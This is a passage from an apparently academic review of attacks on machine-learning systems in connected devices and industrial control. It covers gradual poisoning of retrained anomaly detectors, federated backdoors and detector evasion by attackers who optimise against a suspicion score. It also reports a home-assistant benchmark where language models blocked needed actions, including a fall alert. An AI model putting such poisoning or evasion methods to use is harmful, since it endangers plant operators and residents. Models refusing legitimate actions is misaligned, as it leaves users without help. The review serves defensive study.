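Keeping more data points also slows the attacker. An attacker with full control needs 5n false points to move a detector that keeps only its latest n points by a distance of 5r. If the detector starts with n points and keeps every point, the attacker needs at least n × (e⁵ − 1), or about 147n. But such a detector also adapts very slowly to legitimate change, which defeats the purpose of retraining it.

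The weekly example is simpler than a real attack. Readings that stay at exactly 2.9 for a week look like a stuck sensor, and a detector that also updated its standard deviation would narrow its limits as the readings grew more uniform. An attacker would have to imitate normal variation and keep the average further inside the limit, which would slow the shift.

### When the system shapes its own training data

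Feedback can produce the situation in the table's second row. Suppose a cooling controller uses the learned mean as its target. The false readings raise the mean a little, the controller moves the room to the new target, and the uncompromised sensors correctly report the change. Their readings no longer pull the mean back, so the upper limit disappears.

A heating system could influence its own training data indirectly. If its model wrongly decides that nobody uses the study in the evening, the room stays cold and the family avoids it. The motion detector then records few movements, and retraining reinforces the mistake. An attacker might need to cause only the first few errors. An ordinary classifier can have the same problem, for example when a spam filter hides messages that its user would have marked as wanted. But a heating system also changes how people use the room.

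Alarms also affect what the detector learns, because it excludes the readings that trigger them. Once the attacker in the first row has raised the mean to 5.8, genuine readings around 0 are outside the detector's limits. If the attack then stops, the detector raises constant alarms and excludes the genuine readings that would correct it. It cannot recover until someone resets it, although the alarms would at least show that something is wrong.

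### Poisoning a water plant's detector

In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) tested gradual poisoning on recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large error suggests something unusual. Engineers retrain such detectors as a plant changes. The paper cites work by Zizzo and colleagues in which a detector trained on one recording of a test plant was useless on a later recording because the data had drifted.

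The simulated attacker controlled one water-level sensor and wanted the detector to accept a false level that would make a tank overflow or run dry. The controller and the detector received the same false readings, and the detector learned only from data that raised no alarm. The simpler of the two attack methods worked like this:

1. Take a normal sequence of readings and the false sequence that the detector should eventually accept.
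2. Create a new sequence halfway between them.
3. If it raises an alarm, try a smaller step. Otherwise, add it to the training data and retrain the detector.
4. Repeat from the new sequence until the detector accepts the false one.

The other method calculated how each change to a poisoned sequence would affect the retrained network and adjusted the sequence accordingly. An attack succeeded only if the detector accepted the false readings without raising alarms on normal ones.

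The researchers adapted seven attacks from the original recordings and tried each against detectors that examined sequences of four different lengths. The simpler method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations and the other in 20. The number of poisoned sequences needed ranged from one to more than 30.

These results show that retraining can create a vulnerability even when the attacker controls a single sensor and has to avoid alarms throughout. They are less informative about how easily an outsider could exploit it, because the attacker knew the detector's parameters and retraining schedule. No water flowed during the tests either, so an attack counted as successful if the detector raised no alarm, without any test of whether a tank would overflow.

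The detector was also less strict than it could have been. Most of the tests used an alarm threshold of 0.2, but Kravchik and colleagues found that 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on the plant's data. Lower thresholds forced the attacker to supply more poisoned data and made some attacks impossible. At 0.1, an attack that slowly lowered the reported water level succeeded only against the detector with the shortest sequences.

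Many attacks needed more poisoned data than the original training set contained. Kravchik and colleagues argue that supplying this much data would take long enough to give operators time to notice, and that natural changes in the plant would undo some of the poisoning. Such drift would therefore hinder the attacker as well as help, but they did not test this effect.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier study of the same dataset, reached the opposite result. It reports that an autoencoder retrained during operation resisted all ten relevant poisoning attacks, and suggests that detectors for physical systems may be more robust than image classifiers. The later successful attacks show that this robustness depends on the detector and the attack method.

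### What drift alarms can reveal

Software can also watch for drift and signal when a model needs attention. Three common methods detect it in different ways:

- The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the model's error rate. It raises an alarm when the rate climbs well above its lowest earlier level.
- The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) tracks how many records separate one error from the next. It raises an alarm when errors come closer together, which helps it notice gradual change.
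- Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent values and compares its older and newer parts. If their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part.

DDM's usual rule raises an alarm when p + s exceeds the lowest earlier error rate by three of that rate's standard errors. Here p is the error rate after n records, and s = √(p(1 − p)/n) is its standard error. Suppose a model's error rate is at its lowest so far, 5%, after 1,000 records. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the alarm level is about 7.1%. If the model then starts to get 20% of new records wrong, the alarm comes about 100 records later.

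DDM and EDDM track a model's errors, so they need labels that show which predictions were wrong. A heating system may never receive a label confirming whether the house was empty. An attacker who controls the labels can also make correct predictions look wrong, or wrong ones look correct. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) warn in *Online AutoML* that poisoned data could cause false drift alarms and make a system reset its model too early. An attacker might use this to choose when the system retrains.

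Their experiment used five models that learn from network traffic one record at a time, the kind that online AutoML software selects and configures automatically. The researchers poisoned between 0% and 100% of the training records in a public IoT dataset, either by changing their labels or by adding random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range. They then compared the positions of drift alarms with those of poisoned records, focusing on the EDDM detector because it raised the most alarms.

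Drift alarms rarely fell on poisoned records. With noise in 40% of the training records, one model triggered 24 alarms from the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), only one of which fell on a poisoned record. No alarm fell on a poisoned record in any of the label-changing tests.

These numbers do not show that drift detectors miss poisoning. If 40% of records are poisoned, about 10 of 24 randomly placed alarms should fall on poisoned records. In the tests that changed every training label, every alarm on the training data would have had to fall on a poisoned record. The researchers probably compared alarms from one sequence of records with poisoned records in another, since they monitored the models' predictions but poisoned the training data.

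Exact overlap would be a poor measure even on a single sequence, because errors have to accumulate before they trigger an alarm, with a delay of 100 records in the DDM example. A better test would compare how often alarms occur with and without poisoning, and how soon they occur after poisoning starts.

The alarm counts are also inconclusive. The model that raised 24 alarms raised none without poisoning, but also none when every record contained noise. Another model raised 13 alarms at each of the three published noise levels, including zero noise. Nwokoye and colleagues caution against treating a drift alarm as proof of poisoning.

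Their accuracy figures need similar care. Several models scored 94.2% before the attack, but their other scores match those of a model that always gives the more common answer. Such a model can appear to resist noise because its answer doesn't depend on its inputs. One supposedly protected model scored 90.6% when every label was wrong but only 11.2% when every label was correct. Its defence applied the same attack to a copy of each training record and added the copy to the training data, so changing a wrong label again may have restored the right one.

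In the companion evasion study, the attacker altered inputs but not training data. Training on altered inputs reduced EDDM alarms from 11 to 6 for one model and from 10 to 7 for another, but the second model's accuracy also became lower and less steady. Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that fewer drift alarms do not necessarily mean better adaptation. An owner who judged a model only by its alarms could draw the wrong conclusion in either study.

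### Greenhouses and shared models

Retraining is hard to avoid in greenhouses because plants grow, seasons change and equipment ages. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) examines a control platform used in more than 30 commercial facilities. It lists possible attacks and rates their risks, but Vakhnovskyi did not carry out the attacks, and he works for the company whose platform he analysed.

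One threat closely resembles the water-plant experiment. The platform's anomaly detector retrains on recent data, so an attacker could add small false changes to that data for weeks, until the detector no longer flagged dangerous conditions, and then raise the humidity without triggering an alarm. Vakhnovskyi estimates that grey mould can appear within 48 to 72 hours at a relative humidity above 85%. Mould is a plausible consequence, but it is unknown how many weeks the attacker would need to prepare the detector.

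A second threat targets a small neural network that tunes the climate controller. Slightly biased readings could teach it settings that work in calm conditions but make the temperature swing when someone opens a door. Because the swings would appear only later, they would look like ordinary model drift. A third threat targets software that learns to save energy. An attacker who biased the score it is trained to maximise could make it choose conditions that reduce the electricity bill but slowly damage the crop.

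Facilities on the platform also share model updates through federated learning, and the server averages them. Vakhnovskyi expects between 5 and 30 sites in a typical group, far fewer than the millions of phones that can train a model together. If the server limits each update to a size of 1, one malicious site can shift the average by 0.2 in a group of five, but by only 0.03 in a group of 30. Without a limit, the malicious site can send an update large enough to outweigh all the others.

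The attacker could also plant a backdoor that responds only to a rare combination of carbon dioxide and nutrient levels, then create that combination at another site. Attacks through shared updates have some experimental support. Nwokoye and colleagues cite work by Thien Duc Nguyen and colleagues in which a few malicious participants severely compromised an IoT intrusion detector. That detector classified network traffic, so its failure does not show that a similar attack would make a greenhouse lose a crop.

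Other models adapt even faster through test-time adaptation, adjusting themselves to the inputs they are classifying. One common version subtracts the latest batch's average from each feature value, then divides by the batch's spread. Suppose a gateway processes one image from each of ten cameras together. If the nine unaltered images average 0 on one feature and the attacker's image has a value of 10, the batch average is 1. Subtracting that average makes an unaltered image's value of 0.5 negative, even though the attacker did not tamper with that camera.

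Such an attack could work within a single batch instead of taking weeks, but its effect would end with that batch unless the model kept the adjustment. An attacker at one camera could not use it against another camera that adapts only to its own images. The arithmetic shows how the influence spreads, but a real network has many features and layers, so one shifted value may not change the answer.

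### Whether retraining does more good than harm

Retraining can remove weaknesses as well as add them. It can correct errors caused by drift, so an attacker waiting for a small margin may find that it has grown again. A patch or signal designed for the old model may fail on the new one. Honest data can also reduce the effect of earlier poisoning. If the attacker who controlled a quarter of the readings stopped when the mean reached 0.97, ten weeks of honest readings would bring it down to about 0.10.

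Never retraining the model also causes problems. If a sensor drifts by 0.1 standard deviations a week, a detector with a fixed mean and a limit of 3 will raise constant alarms after about 30 weeks, even without an attack. Vakhnovskyi suggests keeping a fixed model from the day of installation alongside the one that retrains. In the example with full control, the fixed detector would raise an alarm in the second week, when the false readings reach 3.48. The owner would still have to decide whether that alarm meant an attack or ordinary change.

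For greenhouses, Vakhnovskyi proposes using cameras to monitor plant growth as an independent check on the climate sensors. If a crop wilts while the sensors report ideal conditions, the sensors are probably wrong. The check is slow, and an attacker who also controlled the cameras could defeat it, but false climate readings alone would not make the plants look healthy.

Whether a changing environment helps the attacker depends on how much of the training data the attacker can control, how long the effect of poisoned data lasts as the environment changes, and how quickly a model becomes unreliable if it is not retrained. Researchers could measure all three with field data. They would need at least a year of records from working devices, including the raw readings, the data excluded from training, each version of the model, and the dates on which someone cleaned or replaced a sensor. Regular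 measurements with separate instruments would help them tell whether the room or the sensor had changed.

The researchers could then replay the records to two models, one that retrains and one that does not, adding known amounts of poison at different times of year. If the poison's effect usually faded before an attacker could use it, and the fixed model became easier to fool, retraining would help the owner. If the effect lasted through several updates while the fixed model remained accurate, retraining would help the attacker. Replayed records cannot show how a poisoned controller would change its own later readings, so some tests would have to run in a real room, with a separate safety cut-off.

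## Whether defences made for models protect the whole system

Engineers can respond to these attacks by hardening the model to make it harder to fool, or by containing the error so that a wrong output does little damage. A hardened occupancy model would still return "occupied" when an attacker alters its readings. With containment, the model might wrongly return "empty", but a separate frost thermostat would keep the pipes from freezing. A manufacturer can do both, although they draw on the same limited money, processor time and battery power.

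### Training a model to resist

Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs, takes much more computation than ordinary training. If the attack takes ten gradient steps, each update to the model needs eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The manufacturer does this extra computation before the sale, and the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one, which suits small devices. But an owner who retrains the model to keep up with a changing household has to repeat the extra computation each time.

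With sensor data, it is less obvious which alterations to train against. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) tested attacks on five designs of model that recognise people or their activities from the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals, using four public datasets. Simple designs resisted the attacks better than large ones, and activity recognition was much easier to fool than identification. The attacks succeeded far less often when they were limited to changes that a real radio channel could produce.

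A developer who trains a model against arbitrary changes may therefore reduce its accuracy on normal data to stop attacks that nobody could transmit. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also describe a trade-off in adversarial training between robustness, accuracy and delay on small devices. Their attack results are component-level because they count wrong labels, not the effects on the whole system. A wrong label matters more if it stops a fall alarm from calling for help than if it changes an entry in an activity log.

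Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee instead of a test result. It runs the model on many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all noisy copies would give that answer, no change shorter than this can alter it:

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The guarantee doesn't cover a sticker that turns 100 black pixels white, because on a scale from 0 to 1 that change has length 10. Running the model hundreds of times per input is also too slow for many sensors. Xu and Li consider such certificates more useful in design and testing than on the device, and warn that retraining the model or replacing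 a sensor may invalidate them.

No amount of hardening helps when the model is already right, as it was in the laser and ultrasound attacks on voice assistants.

### Screening the inputs

A detector of adversarial inputs leaves the model unchanged and gives each input a suspicion score. If the score is too high, the system can reject the input, take another reading or ask for a review. Xu and Li reviewed 74 studies and sorted the detectors into six families by the evidence they use.

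| Evidence | What the detector checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input consistency | Whether the answer survives rounding, smoothing or compression | An attacker can allow for the transformation |
| Feature statistics | Whether the model's internal values resemble those for normal inputs | Normal values differ between devices and over time |
| Predictive uncertainty | Whether the model's confidence is low | Models can be confident and wrong |
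| Reconstruction | Whether a second model can rebuild the input accurately | New but harmless conditions also rebuild badly |
| Runtime context | Whether the input fits earlier readings, other sensors and the protocol | It needs reliable records and knowledge of the system |
| Fusion | Several of these together | The parts may share a weakness |

An input-consistency detector could check the inputs to the four-reading occupancy model by rounding every reading to the nearest 0.2, running the model again and raising an alarm if the two answers disagree. The unaltered readings give a sum of 0.17, or "occupied", and still give "occupied" after rounding, so there is no alarm. An attacker who shifts each reading by 0.09 in the most damaging direction lowers the sum to −0.01, or "empty". After rounding, the altered readings give 0.10, or "occupied", so the detector raises an alarm.

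An attacker who knows about the rounding can shift each reading by 0.11 instead, an increase of 0.02. The sum is then −0.05 before rounding and −0.16 after it. Both sums give the answer "empty", so the detector raises no alarm.

More generally, an attacker who knows the detector can include its suspicion score, D, in the optimisation:

maximise over δ the loss J(θ, x + δ, y) − λ·D(x + δ)

λ sets how much the attacker values staying hidden. Xu and Li therefore treat a test with fixed attacks as evidence that a detector can separate two sets of data, not as evidence of security. They want researchers to report how many attacks succeed despite the detector. If an attack fools the model in 90% of attempts and the detector rejects 80% of those, 18% of attempts succeed. If the attacker adapts and the detector rejects only 10%, 81% succeed.

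A detector that fails against a fully informed attacker may still stop a less informed one. Xu and Li suggest varying what the attacker knows to find out whether protection declines gradually or depends on one secret, such as the rounding step.

They also list seven constraints that determine whether a detector can work outside the laboratory.

| Constraint | Effect on detection | Suggested response |
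|---|---|---|
| Little computing power and memory | Rules out large sets of models or reference data | Run simple checks on the device and heavier ones at the gateway |
| Tight time limits | A long check may finish too late | Report the worst-case delay and allow early decisions |
| Limited battery | Constant monitoring drains it | Check at intervals or after particular events |
| Varied hardware | Normal data differ between devices | Calibrate each type of device and test across types |
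| Privacy | Raw data may have to stay on site | Calculate scores locally and send as little as possible |
| Changing conditions | Harmless changes raise alarms | Monitor the calibration and update thresholds |
| Safety-critical responses | Missed attacks and false alarms have unequal costs | Set thresholds according to the risk and the response |

These constraints can conflict. Calibrating each device separately makes its scores more reliable, but someone has to repeat the work whenever conditions change. Xu and Li also find that studies rarely report energy use, long-term drift or maintenance costs, so a detector's published accuracy is a poor guide to whether a factory could run it for years.

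### False alarms at 30 frames a second

Suppose a detector examines every frame from a camera that runs at 30 frames per second, and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal frames. The camera produces 108,000 frames an hour, so the detector raises 108 false alarms an hour, or 2,592 a day. If a ten-second attack happens once a month and the detector flags 99% of the attack's 300 frames, it raises 297 true alarms and almost 78,000 false ones that month, so fewer than one alarm in 250 is genuine.

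A common remedy is to alert someone only after several flagged frames in a row. If false alarms are independent, requiring two in a row reduces them from 108 an hour to about one every nine hours, and requiring three reduces them to about one a year. But they may not be independent, because glare or a passing shadow can last for many frames. The clustered column below assumes the same 0.1% of flagged frames, but with a 90% chance that a false alarm continues into the next frame, and counts each unbroken run as one alert. The last column assumes that the detector has an independent 80% chance of flagging each attacked frame.

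| Flagged frames required in a row | False alerts per hour, independent | False alerts per hour, clustered | Average time to an alert during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 11 | 0.04 seconds |
| 2 | 0.11 | 9.7 | 0.09 seconds |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 8.7 | 0.16 seconds |
| 10 | Almost none | 4.2 | 1.4 seconds |
| 30 | Almost none | 0.5 | 134 seconds |

With clustering, a short rule barely reduces false alerts, and a long rule raises the alarm too late. A car at 30 mph travels about 19 metres in 1.4 seconds, more than the 15 metres the simulated car needed to stop in the stop-sign tests. The 30-frame rule takes more than two minutes because it needs 30 flagged frames in a row, and a single missed frame restarts the count. Requiring any 20 flagged frames out of 30 would usually produce an alert within a second, but it would also produce about 1.5 false alerts an hour.

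If a monitor waits for two suspicious frames in a row before raising an alert, an attacker can also evade it by spacing out the altered frames. Sahu and colleagues greatly reduced one driving model's score by blurring only one frame in eleven. Such a monitor would never raise an alert against this attack, even if it recognised every blurred frame.

### Containing the error

A check against a physical model tests whether the plant could have produced a reading. In the first worked example, the boiler warmed the living room from 18.6 °C to 19.3 °C in twenty minutes. A program that uses this rate can reject a reading of 25 °C one minute later, whatever caused it. It can't reject false readings that rise at a believable rate, which is how a stealthy attack stays hidden. Xu and Li add that an attacker may forge, replay or delay the records these checks depend on, so the records need timestamps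 and proof of origin.

Limits on actions work even when nobody notices the attack. Suppose a learned model opens an irrigation valve that delivers 10 litres a minute, and an independent timer closes it after 15 minutes. A fooled model can then release at most 150 litres per opening. But if the model can reopen the valve at once, the timer does not limit the total, and the garden also needs a daily cap. Limits on single actions have the weakness that Ma and colleagues describe, since steps that are each safe can be harmful together.

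Engineers also have to choose a fallback state for when the software rejects the model's output. Switching the boiler off is safe in summer, but in winter the pipes may freeze and burst. A delivery robot can usually stop where it is, unless it is on a level crossing. In both cases the best fallback is often a simple controller that doesn't use the model, such as a thermostat that turns the boiler on below 5 °C.

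Human confirmation suits slow or rare actions, such as unlocking a door for a visitor, but it is too slow to stop an attack like the dirty-road patch.

### A fixed catalogue of actions

Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, built a form of containment for language models that manage a network's defences. Their system, ASPO, runs on a gateway:

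1. Ordinary software summarises the network traffic, including the suspected attack, its severity and the gateway's spare resources.
2. Language models propose responses from a catalogue of ten, such as blocking an address or separating part of the network.
3. A fixed program chooses the highest-scoring combination that contains no conflicting measures and stays within limits on processor use, memory, delay and energy.
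4. Another language model writes a plan for carrying out that combination. Fixed rules check the plan, and a last language model audits it.
5. If the plan fails, the gateway falls back on a basic measure, such as limiting the rate of traffic.

A manipulated language model can therefore change which measures the system considers, but it cannot add new ones to the catalogue of ten. This holds only if the catalogue, the optimising program, the list of conflicts and the final checks are intact. Jamshidi and colleagues trust all of these and exclude attacks on the hardware, but they treat traffic, sensor reports and the language models' proposals as possibly hostile.

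Under these assumptions, the attacker may distort the reported resources, which the optimising program uses to decide what the gateway can run. A plan "within budget" may therefore exceed the gateway's real resources. Some choices in the catalogue could also cause harm. For example, an attacker who made a smoke detector's traffic look malicious might get the gateway to block it.

Jamshidi and colleagues tested ASPO on ten Raspberry Pi computers by replaying recorded attacks. They gave the system the correct label for each attack, so detection errors played no part. In a run of 500 decisions, the final checks rejected 496 plans and the gateway used its fallback. In a run of 1,000, they rejected 995, so the experiment mostly tested the fallback. The researchers present the rejections as strict enforcement, but the reasons they list account for only 22 of the 496 and 40 of the 995.

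They argue mathematically that the design resists manipulated prompts, but did not test it against any. They prove that an attack leaves the chosen measures unchanged, but only if it does not change which combination scores highest. The median decision took more than 22 seconds, which may be acceptable for rearranging a network but not for controlling a moving machine. All ten measures are network defences, so applying the idea to physical devices would need a catalogue of physical actions, each with its own limits.

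### When to act, refuse or ask

A home assistant has to recognise real commands as well as reject false ones. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell a resident's request from speech on television, text on a screen or a conversation between other people. They scripted and acted out 19 scenes in a home. Two were still images with a question about whether a room was occupied. The other 17 were video clips, each paired with a possible action that the model had to execute, block or ask the user about. Only three clips called for action, including one of a real fall.

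The researchers compared conventional detectors, single models that process images or sound, and groups of models that vote, take specialist roles or settle disagreements. They judged what a conventional wake-word, body-pose or text detector would do in each scene without running one, and concluded that it would trigger the action every time.

| Set-up | Acted wrongly, out of 14 | Acted when needed, out of 3 |
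|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors, as the researchers expected them to behave | 14 | 3 |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 |
| Vision model with a scene description | 1 | 0 |
| Vision model with a speech transcript | 4 | 0 |
| Audio-visual model | 1 | 0 |
| Three votes | 1 | 0 |
| Specialist roles | 0 | 0 |
| One model settling disagreements | 1 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the language models acted wrongly at most once and never completed a needed action, but their detailed results, shown in the table, contain an exception to each claim. Still, the models were generally too cautious, and every language-model set-up missed the fall. The specialist group blocked everything and scored 82.4% for accuracy because 14 of the 17 clips call for no action. The audio-visual model appeared careful because it asked the user in 16 of the 17 clips, but its decision changed in 16 clips across repeated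 runs with a similar prompt.

The researchers suggest sending each decision to whichever method suits it. They calculate that a perfect choice between the conventional detectors and the vision model would be right in 94.1% of clips, but they did not build a system to make that choice. The figure is weak support for the idea because a perfect choice assumes that the right answer is already known. On that assumption, even choosing between "always act" and "always block" would score 100%.

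Three clips are also too few to measure usefulness, because a model that completed 60% of genuine requests would still fail all three about 6% of the time. The scenes contained misleading sights and sounds, but no attacker had adjusted them to fool a particular model, so a deliberate attack may cause more wrong actions than these counts show.

### When the defence does the damage

An attacker may want a system to refuse to act. Xu and Li list floods of alerts and the wrongful isolation of devices as possible attack goals, along with wrong predictions.

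Suppose a factory's detector causes one false shutdown a week, and each stops production for two hours, for a total of 104 hours a year. If a successful attack would stop production for 500 hours and happens once in ten years, a detector that blocks 90% of attacks saves an average of 45 hours a year. The detector therefore causes more lost production time than it prevents, although a risk of injury could still justify it. If each alarm instead triggered a one-minute check with a second sensor, and that check dismissed the false alarms, they would stop production for less than an hour a year.

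An attacker who finds a pattern that always triggers the detector could make the shutdowns daily, stopping the factory for a total of 730 hours a year without fooling the production model. A false-alarm rate measured on normal data does not limit how often this could happen.

Escalation can overload a system in a similar way. Consider a gateway that receives 300 frames a second from ten cameras and can run 20 detailed checks a second. Normally, 0.1% of frames need a detailed check, or about one every three seconds. An attacker who makes every frame from one camera look suspicious raises demand to 30 checks a second. After a minute, about 600 frames are waiting, and a warning from another camera has to wait half a minute to be checked. Reserving some capacity for each camera would confine the delays to the attacked camera. Average processing times measured in normal conditions would not reveal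 the problem.

### Which defence each view favours

Researchers who see attacks on AIoT as familiar attacks on new surfaces have the most reason to harden the model, since they expect existing methods to carry over. Those who see a different kind of threat place more emphasis on checks after the model, such as the gate that Radanliev and colleagues propose in front of the actuators.

Those who argue that systems filter errors would strengthen trackers and similar components, and harden a model only where tests of the whole system show that its errors get through. Control theorists would first ask whether the system is unstable and whether the attacker controls every sensor. If both are true, a hardened model and a standard anomaly detector may both fail, and adding an independent sensor would be more useful.

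None of these researchers compared hardening with containment on the same machine. Such a test would need four versions of a machine such as a robot arm: one without added defences, one with a hardened model, one with action limits and a fallback, and one with both. The attacker would have to adapt to each version. Researchers would record collisions, failed tasks and needless stops, both during attacks and in normal use, because a robot that never moved would seem safe if they counted only collisions. They would also need to include attacks that the model interprets correctly, such as a false spoken command, because hardening should make no difference against them.

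### What official guidance asks for

Governments have issued advice without such a comparison. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and operational technology means the systems that control physical processes, such as water treatment. The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure and is not legally binding. Its main recommendations on control are to:

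- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision;
- define safe operating limits, and return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI falls short of them;
- train staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and to run the equipment by hand;
- test AI away from live equipment first, and include altered inputs and poisoned data among the threats;
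- ask suppliers for the ability to switch AI features off.

Most of these measures aim to contain harm. CISA adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It also warns that human oversight has limits where AI directly influences control, because problems can grow before an operator notices them. Operators should know a system's ratio of false alarms to true ones, since alarm errors can distract staff and cause needless downtime.

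Rules for connected consumer products concentrate on conventional security. The European standard ETSI EN 303 645, from 2020, prohibits universal default passwords and calls for manufacturers to handle vulnerability reports and keep software updated. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, makes similar duties binding, and most of them apply from December 2027 under the Act as adopted. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and supply security updates. The Act also requires designs that reduce the impact of an incident, which could include limits on physical actions. But neither text sets a specific test for how a device behaves after an attacker fools its model.
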